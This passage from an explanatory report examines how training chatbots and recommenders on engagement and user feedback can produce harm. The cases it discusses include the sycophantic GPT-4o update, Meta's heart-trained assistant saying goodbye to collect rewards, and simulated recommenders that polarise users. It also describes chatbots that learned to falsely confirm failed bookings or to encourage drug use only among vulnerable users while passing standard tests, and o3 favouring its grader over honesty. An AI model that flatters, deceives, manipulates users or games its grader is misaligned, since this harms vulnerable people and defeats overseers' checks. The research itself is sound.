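| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Rewarding continued conversation lengthened conversations the most and improved retention the least. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points, so the gap between the first row and the last is probably real. One explanation is that a message complaining about a bad reply still counts as continuing the conversation. Coming back weeks later requires a new decision, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model of the impulsive and reflective selves.

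*Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) found a similar pattern among users of Zo, an older Microsoft chatbot. The 10% of users with the longest conversations had fewer conversations, and the 10% with the most conversations had shorter ones. This is only a correlation, whereas Chai assigned its users at random.

Chai's headline figures, conversations up to 70% longer and retention more than 30% higher, came from different tests. The version that raised retention by 30% lengthened conversations by only 17%. Conversation length also depends on more than the quality of the replies. Adding a one-second delay shortened conversations by 3%.

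Irvine and colleagues considered engagement the critical property of a social chatbot, and they didn't report whether users were better off. In the same month, March 2023, a Belgian newspaper reported the death of a man who had been talking to a Chai chatbot called Eliza about his fears for the climate. According to The Markup's *In AI We Don't Trust* (2023), he talked to it more and more, and it encouraged him when he expressed suicidal thoughts. He died by suicide six weeks after the conversations began. His widow believes he would still be alive without those conversations.

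In a report copied in the AI Incident Database, one of Chai's founders said that "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was the company's own work. This doesn't show that the optimisation contributed to the man's death, because a chatbot without it might have replied in the same way. But if the company measures only conversation length and retention, it will count a user who chats more and more as a success.

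### Replies that provoke an answer

Some signals reward worse behaviour than others. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) compared several, using 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot, a chatbot that Meta had released to the public. The researchers trained a separate classifier to predict each signal. BlenderBot then wrote 20 possible replies to a message, and the researchers kept the one the classifier scored highest.

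Crowdworkers compared these replies with the original chatbot's, and GPT-3.5 checked both for unwanted behaviour. The table's second column is the percentage of comparisons the new replies won minus the percentage they lost.

| Signal | Wins minus losses | Controversial | Unfriendly | Seeks information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% | 32.5% |
| User replies | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% | 47.5% |
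| User writes at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% | 46.0% |
| Positive reply of at least 5 words | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% | 41.0% |
| Joyful reply of at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% | 49.0% |

When the chatbot chose replies that people were likely to answer, crowdworkers judged it no better, and it became more controversial and unfriendly. Pang and colleagues suggest that it may have been provoking users into responding. Every signal also made the chatbot seek information more often, probably because people tend to answer questions.

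The crowdworkers' favourite version, trained on long replies, was also less friendly than the original. A developer who looked only at which replies people preferred would have chosen it without noticing that it was less friendly. Positive and joyful replies were safer signals on these measures, but the researchers point out that a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects, such as injustice or a user's misfortune.

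The evidence is fairly weak. The percentages move in steps of half a point, which suggests about 200 replies per signal. If so, the rise from 17.0% to 24.5% is only 15 extra controversial replies, which could be due to chance. The researchers also didn't release the new versions to users, so they couldn't check whether the chosen replies led to longer or happier conversations.

### Training on hearts

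Meta ran a live test in which Han and colleagues trained its general assistant, Meta AI, on the heart reactions that users leave on about 0.1% of its messages. They collected a million replies, oversampling those with hearts to make up 10% of the total, and trained a small version of Llama 3 to predict whether a reply would get one. Given one reply with a heart and one without, this reward model scored the first higher about 85% of the time.

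The researchers then tested whether the reward model could predict how users would react overall to a new version of the assistant. They had ten earlier versions answer the same 10,000 prompts and used the reward model to score the answers. A version's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that Meta had measured when it tested that version on real users. However, Meta hadn't trained any of the ten versions directly for hearts, and a score can become less reliable once a model is trained to raise it.

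For the main experiment, the researchers trained three versions of a larger Llama 3 model. In all three, the reward for helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and the reward for safety had a weight of 0.3. The weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

| Measure | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
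| Unsafe replies in a safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The aggressive version raised hearts from about 1,000 to 1,280 per million replies. The true increase was probably between 19% and 37%. For the moderate version, it could be from about 1% to 19%.

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one, but these percentages are hard to interpret because the helpfulness score has no natural zero. The score comes from a reward model trained on annotators' choices between pairs of answers. On the usual reading of such scores, the aggressive version's drop of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time.

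Most visibly, the assistant became more cheerful. It also started ending conversations, because users often leave a heart when they say goodbye. When one user typed gibberish several times, the aggressive version said goodbye each time. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. A sleep assistant trained this way might say good night to the woman instead of asking about her medication.

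The farewells, which Han and colleagues call reward hacking, account for little of the 28% increase in hearts. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get a heart as the average message. At that rate, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by only about 2%. Most of the increase probably came from the warmer tone. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

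The reward model worked as intended, since users did leave more hearts. The weakness was in the signal, because a heart is poor evidence that an answer is useful or true. Han and colleagues found that their reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones and sometimes penalised the assistant for rightly refusing a request.

They had chosen hearts partly because people who gave them were more likely to keep using the assistant. In their data, users whose rate of hearts was ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of retention. They adjusted for how much people used the assistant that day, but this is still a correlation. People who already like the assistant may be more likely both to leave hearts and to come back. If so, training it to get more hearts might not improve retention.

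The aggressive version raised the share of replies with a heart by 0.028 percentage points. Even if hearts did cause retention at that rate, this would increase the odds of retention by only about 0.02%. Han and colleagues didn't report whether people who used that version were more likely to stay.

### When the reward model was wrong

A more recent paper from Meta describes a different failure, in which the predicted reward rose and engagement fell. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) covers 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta released eight of these versions after the public launch in July 2024 and tested each for a week.

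The company tracked *breadth*, how regularly the average user engaged during the week, and *depth*, the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at all. Seven of the eight versions raised both, breadth by up to 8.8% and depth by up to 19.4%.

Depth can be misleading on its own, because it leaves out people who stop using the product. Suppose 50 users send 2 messages each and another 50 send 20 each, for an average of 11. If 25 of the users who send 2 leave, the average rises to 14, although nobody is sending more messages. This probably doesn't explain Meta's best results, since breadth rose too.

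Hearts and other reactions played a smaller part in this project. Nie and colleagues found behavioural signals noisy even after heavy filtering, so the main reward came from trained annotators, who judged which of two replies was more engaging. They tried five behavioural signals and kept two, a thumbs-up and whether the user continued within ten minutes, which they used to help choose training examples.

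On conversations from real users, the reward model scored version 12's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. On conversations from Meta's internal testing, the figure was only 43.7%. When Meta released version 12, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. The researchers concluded that training had pushed the model towards replies that the reward model couldn't score reliably.

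Version 12 also used far more emojis. The researchers saw this as part of the problem, but emoji use had already jumped in version 11, one of the most successful versions. Meta now treats a preference rate above 65% as a warning sign and aims for about 60%.

An A/B test revealed this failure because the goal was engagement and engagement fell. It wouldn't have revealed the harm if a version had raised engagement in a harmful way. The main qualities Nie and colleagues monitored included preachiness, needless refusals and positive sentiment. The share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, which they counted as an improvement. None of these measures would show whether a character was flattering people or whether people felt better after talking to it.

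### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

The sycophantic version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 had done well in A/B tests. The update included a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes such as better memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

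An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary reward is 1.0 for an honest reply and 0.8 for a flattering one, while the thumbs reward is 0.5 for the honest reply and 0.9 for the flattering one. If the thumbs reward has weight *w*, the totals are

honest: 1.0 + 0.5*w*

flattering: 0.8 + 0.9*w*.

Once *w* exceeds 0.5, the flattering reply earns more reward than the honest one, although the primary reward hasn't changed.

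OpenAI did not catch the problem in its checks before the release. Its automatic evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The A/B tests counted thumbs ratings, choices between two replies and patterns of use, which made them a poor check on the new reward, because a model trained to get thumbs-up will do well in a test that counts them. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users in the tests had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

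The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable and changed its instructions, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

### What employees told reporters

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some anonymously, for their *New York Times* article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that people inside the company called the withdrawn version HH. The table compares their account with OpenAI's.

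| Question | What OpenAI states | What employees told the reporters |
|---|---|---|
| How did it do in A/B tests? | Users seemed to like it | Users preferred its replies and were more likely to return daily |
| What did testers object to? | It felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style | It was too eager to continue conversations and praised users extravagantly |

The most important addition is that, according to four employees, HH stood out among a handful of candidates partly because people were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI says only that its tests included "usage patterns". Neither OpenAI nor the employees say that the company trained the model on return visits. But a company that makes many versions and releases the one people return to most is still optimising for return visits, even if no reward in training is based on them.

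The two accounts also differ on the cause. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to conversations that users had liked. OpenAI itself is more cautious and attributes the problem to a combination of changes. Neither of its statements compares the same update with and without the thumbs reward, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from that reward.

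Removing the update didn't solve the problem either. OpenAI replaced HH with GG, the March version, which it described as more balanced. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had been too sycophantic.

Earlier training on users' choices may help explain this. People who worked on GPT-4o told *The Wall Street Journal* that OpenAI had trained it on choices between pairs of replies, which ChatGPT asked users to make millions of times a day (reprinted in Low, 2025, *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*). Early versions trained heavily on these choices hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did very well on a public site where people vote for the better of two answers. Daily users also increased, which one person described as a "'wow' bump". Some staff had warned that relying too much on such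 signals could make the model unsafe.

The *Times* found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died. We can't tell from these cases how many of the people would have become ill anyway, or which part of the training mattered.

OpenAI still uses feedback from users. It told the *Journal* that it had adjusted its training to limit the influence of this feedback, which it balances with expert review. In October 2025, according to employees, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. In December, Altman asked staff for "better use of user signals". OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* say that a 2026 model, GPT-5.3 Instant, "directly reflects user feedback" on tone and conversational flow, but don't explain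 how.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. By then only 0.1% of users chose it each day, according to Fortune (2026), but some were deeply attached to it and felt that it understood them in a way newer models didn't. Their loyalty would look like success in a retention figure, whether GPT-4o had helped them, they had become dependent on it, or both.

### Romantic messages and long conversations

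Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that using chatbots had harmed them psychologically. All the logs showed signs of delusional thinking, and about 81% of the conversations were with GPT-4o.

A language model labelled each message for 28 features, such as whether the chatbot claimed to have feelings. The researchers then estimated how many more messages followed a message with each feature, adjusting for its position in the conversation. After a romantic message from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after a message that wasn't romantic.

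The study can't show that flirting keeps people talking, or that training for engagement therefore taught chatbots to flirt. One reason is that romantic messages may not have lengthened the conversations. Someone with a free evening might chat for hours and become affectionate, but ask only one quick question on a busy morning. Romantic messages would then predict long conversations even if they had no effect on length. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that romantic talk could be a result of heavy use as well as a cause.

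Even if romantic messages did keep people talking, this wouldn't show where the chatbot learned to write them. It could have learned them from novels in its training data, from annotators who liked warm replies, or from a user who asked it to play a lover. The logs contain no information about rewards and don't compare models trained with different rewards. The researchers also had too little data to compare GPT-4o with GPT-5.

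The participants were also unusual. Moore and colleagues recruited people who reported harm, many through a support group, and left out logs without signs of delusion. Romantic messages might predict something different among people who use a companion app happily. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT that included ordinary users. Those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, but people who are already lonely or unwell may use it more.

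A company could test the effects of rewarding engagement by randomly assigning users to two versions of a chatbot that differ only in whether training rewarded engagement, then comparing how often each version declares love or claims to be conscious. Chai and Meta ran very similar tests but reported mainly on engagement and style. Other researchers have made the comparison with simulated vulnerable users, which avoids exposing real people to a manipulative chatbot.

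## Can a system learn to manipulate users to raise its reward?

If a system's reward comes from users' reactions, and its outputs can change what users want, believe or do, then it can raise its reward by changing users. This can happen without any intention to manipulate, as long as training reinforces outputs that lead to better reactions later.

### Planning ahead

In this invented example, a feed shows a woman one video a day for two days and earns a reward of 1 for each click. She clicks on gardening videos 50% of the time and on conspiracy videos 20% of the time. But seeing a conspiracy video, whether or not she clicks on it, makes her curious and raises the chance that she clicks on the next one to 90%.

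| Day 1 | Day 2 | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Gardening | Gardening | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Gardening | Conspiracy | 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 |
| Conspiracy | Gardening | 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 |
| Conspiracy | Conspiracy | 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1 |

A system that maximises only the next click shows gardening on both days, because gardening gets 0.5 clicks and the alternative gets 0.2. If the system plans for both days, it gives up 0.3 clicks on the first day to gain 0.4 on the second. Each further day would add another 0.4 clicks, so the incentive grows with the length of the plan.

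Maximising only the next click doesn't remove the problem, though. In 2024 Carroll and colleagues gave the example of clickbait, which attracts clicks now but makes users trust the recommendations less later. A system that maximised only the next click would always choose it, while one that planned further ahead would avoid it. They note that YouTube explored longer planning partly for this reason.

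A system can also change people simply by repeating itself. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, study a mathematical model in which people move towards content they like and away from content they dislike. A person's liking for an item, *a*, runs from −1 to 1. Each time she sees the item, the quantity

1/*a*² − 1

shrinks by a factor of (1 + *η*)², where *η* measures how easily she changes. If *η* is 0.1 and she starts with a faint liking of 0.2, her liking reaches 0.81 after 20 showings and 0.96 after 30. A recommender could therefore get excellent ratings by finding anything she doesn't dislike and showing it over and over. High ratings would say little about whether it had found what suited her. The model leaves out boredom, and Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that people tire quickly of very similar recommendations.

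### Simulated recommender systems

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a recommender would learn to change its users' preferences. The simulated users gradually adopted preferences they expected the recommender to satisfy. Users with certain preferences were also easier to please because their choices were more predictable. The researchers trained one recommender to maximise engagement with the next item and another to maximise it over the whole interaction.

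The table shows three scores for the items users chose: one by their preferences at the time, one by the preferences they started with, and one by the preferences they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Starting preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next item only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
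| Long-term, penalised for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one by moving users to a narrow range of preferences. By the users' original standards, what they ended up choosing was worth nothing. The long-term recommender would still have won an A/B test that measured engagement. The short-sighted recommender shifted preferences in the same direction, but less.

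The third recommender also earned reward for items that users would have liked with their starting preferences or with the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations. It lost some engagement but kept users' preferences much closer to both. This recommender had access to the simulated users' true preferences, but one trained on a model learned from their past choices did almost as well.

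The researchers say they chose a setup in which the long-term system would act on its incentive to shift preferences, and that not all real settings are like this. The experiment therefore shows that a standard method can find a strategy for shifting preferences when one exists, but it doesn't show how often such strategies exist.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes a similar result with political news. It defines a recommender as exploiting *user tampering* if the recommender would have learned to recommend something else in a world where its recommendations couldn't affect people's preferences.

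In their simulation, the system recommended 30 articles to each user, choosing each time between a left-wing, centrist and right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on left-wing articles and 10% for each of the others. Drawing on studies of polarisation, the researchers assumed that seeing articles from the opposing side made people more likely to click on articles from their own, up to a 75% chance.

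The system learned a three-stage strategy. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it tested which side the user was on. In the second quarter, it mostly showed her articles from the other side, although she rarely clicked on them. For the rest of the session, it showed her articles from her own side, which she now clicked on more often. It used the same strategy on partisan users it hadn't been trained on, but treated centrists differently because it couldn't polarise them.

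A much simpler recommender earned similar rewards by choosing sources at random for the first third of the session and then repeating whichever had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training kept producing the polarising strategy when a safer one was nearly as good. But the random stage also showed people articles from the other side, so the simple recommender benefited from some polarisation too.

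### Which preferences should count?

Carroll and colleagues' 2024 framework shows why preventing manipulation by giving the system a better objective is difficult. In the framework, the reward for an action can depend on the person's current state of mind, which the action may change.

In their main example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob initially values this at −100, but once he believes the theories, he values further exposure at +100. If the system adds up his reactions as they occur, three rounds of exposure earn −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, compared with 0 for leaving him alone. Bob approves of what happened once he has been converted, although he would have been appalled by it beforehand.

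The researchers compared eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose judgement counts.

| Whose judgement counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Converting him pays, because he will like what follows |
| Bob's at the end | Converting him pays even in a single round, because his earlier objections don't count |
| Bob's at the start | It can hold him to views he would have outgrown, and can still change him for the worse |
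| Bob's as he would have become without the system | It can't help him do better than that, and can still influence him in unwanted ways |
| Bob's at each moment, but the system may not alter how his preferences develop | There may be almost nothing useful it can do |
| Bob's about the next step only | It may choose clickbait, and it is less capable |
| That of one version of Bob, chosen by the designers | The designers have to decide which Bob is right |
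| Every possible Bob's, compared with having no system | In this example, only doing nothing is acceptable |

A system that serves the original Bob, as in the third row, has no reason to create a new one, but it can still lead to a bad outcome. The researchers take a counterexample from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original wishes would urge him to become a poet and keep urging him while he was miserable. The second row shows a risk of hindsight feedback, because a person can give a favourable judgement if the system has changed her standards in the meantime.

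The framework doesn't distinguish good influence from bad. The figures for Bob could also describe him hating exercise until he took it up and then loving it, a change many people would want the system to encourage. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept a very cautious system or judge for themselves which kinds of influence are acceptable. They don't think the problem is hopeless, since people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of changing preferences.

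### Chatbots trained on thumbs-up

Unlike a recommender, which chooses from existing items, a chatbot can write whatever earns approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on ratings from other language models playing users. In each round, the chatbot held many conversations, and the researchers kept those with especially good or bad ratings. They trained the chatbot on these with KTO, the method for learning from praise and complaints, then repeated the process with the new version until the ratings stopped improving.

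They chose four settings in which they expected trouble.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking through a problem, such as a temptation to use drugs | Support for what the user wanted to do | To encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking a trip, where the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the failure | To say the booking had succeeded, to talk the user out of the trip, or to carry on as if nothing had happened |
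| Deciding whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking | The user doing it and enjoying it | To leave out the dangers |
| Asking about politics | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Llama already had safety training and behaved well at first, except in some of its advice on harmful actions. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. Training Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, had similar effects.

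None of this required long-term planning. The conversations had only one or two exchanges, and with up to ten, training became unstable and produced no significant increase in harm. The chatbot also didn't have to change what people wanted. Users who talked about drugs already wanted approval, and the chatbot learned to give it. In the booking conversations, it led people to believe something false, and in conversations about trying something harmful, it influenced what they did.

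### Targeting the few

In the first experiments, every user rewarded the bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues thought this especially unrealistic for conversations about personal problems, since many people would prefer a difficult truth. They therefore divided these users into two groups. One group rewarded harmful encouragement, and their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other rewarded sound advice and came across as independent.

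Even when the first group was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. To see why the majority's feedback didn't protect them, suppose each user gives 1 to the kind of reply she likes and 0 to the other kind.

| Policy | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Harmful encouragement for everyone | 0.02 |
| Sound advice for everyone | 0.98 |
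| Sound advice for the 98%, encouragement for the 2% | 1.00 |

If the chatbot couldn't tell the two groups apart, sound advice would easily earn more reward. Once it can, the 98% have no effect on how it treats the other 2%. It doesn't need a label to identify them, since the result held when the descriptions no longer implied that these users were gullible. The same ability to tell users apart makes personalisation useful.

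Such targeting is hard to detect. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, chatbots trained on the ratings often scored about the same as the original, and the one that targeted 2% of users showed no difference. The tests didn't contain the cues that triggered the behaviour.

The researchers also let one chatbot write out its reasoning before it answered. It usually justified harmful encouragement as good for the user, sometimes while planning to deceive them. The researchers call this *motivated reasoning*, but caution that written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer.

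### Fixes that helped or backfired

Williams and colleagues first tried adding ordinary safety examples to every round of training. This did little to reduce the harm in the conversations about personal problems, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have underestimated the problem.

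They then had GPT-4o-mini filter out conversations it judged harmful before training. They tried a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point scale of harm, as well as a version that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned instead to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in such bad weather. Travellers would discover a false confirmation by the time they reached the airport, whereas those who decide not to go may never learn that the booking failed.

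In the conversations about personal problems and politics, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from the borderline cases that remained.

### The users were simulated

The most serious objection to these experiments is that the researchers decided which users were vulnerable and what those users would reward. Williams and colleagues concede that the ratings don't represent real users in every setting and that it was unrealistic for harmful actions to turn out well for everyone who tried them.

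They mainly reply that the ratings need to be realistic only for a small minority, because 2% was enough. They also say that testing the method on real people would be expensive and might be unethical. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues, published at about the same time, in which training on human approval led chatbots to mislead real evaluators. They argue that paid evaluators should be harder to exploit than users, because a chatbot usually has no information about the particular evaluator who will judge it.

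The reply is strongest for the booking setting, which relies only on users not seeing that the tool failed. It is weaker for the targeting result, which also requires vulnerable people to rate responses often enough and to be identifiable from what they write. If 2% of users are vulnerable and people rate 0.6% of responses, as the Google developers did, about one response in 8,000 gets a rating from a vulnerable user. A chatbot that sends ten million responses a day would collect about 1,200 such ratings daily. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o suggests that real ratings can contribute to sycophancy, but it isn't evidence of targeting.

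### Competing for an audience

Competition for customers may also reward dishonesty, even if nobody wants it. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. They had each model write two versions for every product, candidate or news story, then trained it on the version that a majority of 20 simulated people preferred. In a second method, shown in the table, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

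The win rate is how often the simulated audience preferred the trained model to the original, so 50% means no improvement. GPT-4o checked the messages for false or misleading claims.

| Task | Model | Win rate | Messages flagged before | Messages flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
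| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models were instructed to be truthful. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more popular and more accurate.

El and Zou's abstract emphasises relative increases. The 188.6% increase in disinformation in Qwen's posts is a rise from about 17 posts to 49 out of 1,024, and the 14.0% increase in misleading sales pitches is a rise from about 23 to 27. For sales and elections, the abstract also pairs the gain from one trained model with the rise in bad behaviour from another, so the table shows the trade-off better.

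The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and similar facts instead of by their life stories, misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric still increased, but disinformation in the campaign statements did not change on average.

In a test with real people, participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the result with simulated customers. The improvement in persuasiveness therefore carried over to people. The test doesn't show that people would keep rewarding false claims, because nobody bought the product and discovered that the "silicone" case was made of something else. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may penalise fabrications that simulated ones can't detect.

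### Learning to please the grader

In these experiments, models learned particular tricks that earned reward. A model might also learn a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and providing it. This is hard to detect from behaviour alone, because as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model behaves just like one that shares their aims.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested for reward-seeking by training two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who prefer finishing the task. If the model seeks the grader's reward, the two copies should behave differently.

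Researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to break a promise of honesty to finish a coding task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it if the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

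Across 14 coding tests, the later versions also tended to favour the grader over users or developers more than the earlier ones did, although the trend varied by test.

This study used automated graders, so its results don't show what training on users' reactions would do. They do suggest that manipulation could spread to new users. If a chatbot has learned to look for whatever its grader rewards, and it treats users' reactions as the grade, it could find and exploit weaknesses that never came up in training.

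### Prediction or influence

An assistant rewarded for the effect of its advice has to change what people do, whereas one rewarded for adherence can succeed by predicting what they will do anyway. The table compares two of the sleep assistant's suggestions with a frightening lie, again using invented figures.

| Advice | Would do it anyway | Do it if advised | Reward for adherence | Reward for effect |
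|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the bedroom dark | 80% | 82% | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| Book the doctor's appointment | 10% | 30% | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Book it, because your heart may be failing | 10% | 55% | 0.55 | 0.45 |

A reward for adherence still favours dark bedrooms, but a reward for the effect now favours inventing a heart condition.

Rewarding adherence doesn't protect against manipulation, though. The same share of people would book the appointment anyway, however the assistant words its advice, so the lie scores higher than the honest version under both rewards. The reward for adherence only adds an easier way to score well. If the assistant's only task were to get people to book appointments, the two rewards would train it to say the same thing.

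Better measurement can't resolve this. If a randomised trial established that the lie raises bookings by exactly 45 percentage points, the reward would be accurate, but the system would still be rewarded for lying. The developer has to decide separately which changes are good for the user and which ways of bringing them about are acceptable, as Carroll and colleagues concluded about Bob.

### How far can AI move people?

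The incentive matters more if AI is good at changing minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Elite debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours, moved people 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

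The AI systems' advantage over human debaters seems to come from the amount of information they provide. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. An AI limited to human speed and length did no better than debaters who had practised against it. In the fourth experiment, AI influenced behaviour as well as opinions, raising more than three times as much real money for charity as professional fundraisers did.

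In those experiments, participants had agreed to discuss the topic. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. In one group, the chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used a normal chatbot, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

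Eight weeks of covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. These shifts correspond to changes of about 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a monthly payment of $1,500.

One reason the covert effect was small is that universal basic income never came up for 40% of the people in the covert group, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to encourage it. If the covert arguments affected only the other 60%, the average effect on them was 0.034 / 0.6, or about 0.057 standard deviations. That is only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation, so hiding the argument in a passing remark probably weakened it too.

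This is reassuring about a chatbot that slips opinions into unrelated conversations, but less so about one that gives advice. The woman who wakes at four brings up her sleep herself and wants the assistant's recommendation, which is closer to the open conversation. Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot secretly instructed to be positive about it. Participants' opinions shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, and the shift was 0.10 three weeks later.

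In all these experiments, the researchers told the AI to persuade, so the results show what it can do on request but not what it would learn to do from users' reactions. Without such instructions, it may do little to persuade people. In Maier and colleagues' study of charitable donations, for example, the chatbot mostly endorsed what people already planned to give.

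## How do users and past recommendations distort the data?

Behavioural data can mislead developers even when a system changes nobody's mind. People can choose only from what the system shows them, so a recommender trained on their responses to its earlier recommendations tends to repeat those recommendations.

### Recommendations that confirm themselves

Suppose a music app has two new songs, A and B, and half of all listeners would like each one. The app plays each song to ten people. By luck, six like A and four like B. From then on, the app plays whichever song has the higher rate of likes. The table shows the expected results if A keeps its lead.

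| Stage | Song A | Song B |
|---|---|---|
| After the first 20 plays | 6 likes in 10 plays (60%) | 4 likes in 10 plays (40%) |
| After 1,000 more plays of the leading song | 506 in 1,010 (50%) | 4 in 10 (40%) |
| After 1,000 more plays, with one in ten chosen at random | 481 in 960 (50%) | 29 in 60 (48%) |

In the second row, the estimate for A has become accurate because the app kept playing it. The estimate for B will stay too low unless A has a bad enough run to fall below 40%. A developer who compared total likes would see 506 for A and 4 for B. The weighting that search engines use to correct for position can't help, because nobody had any chance to like B.

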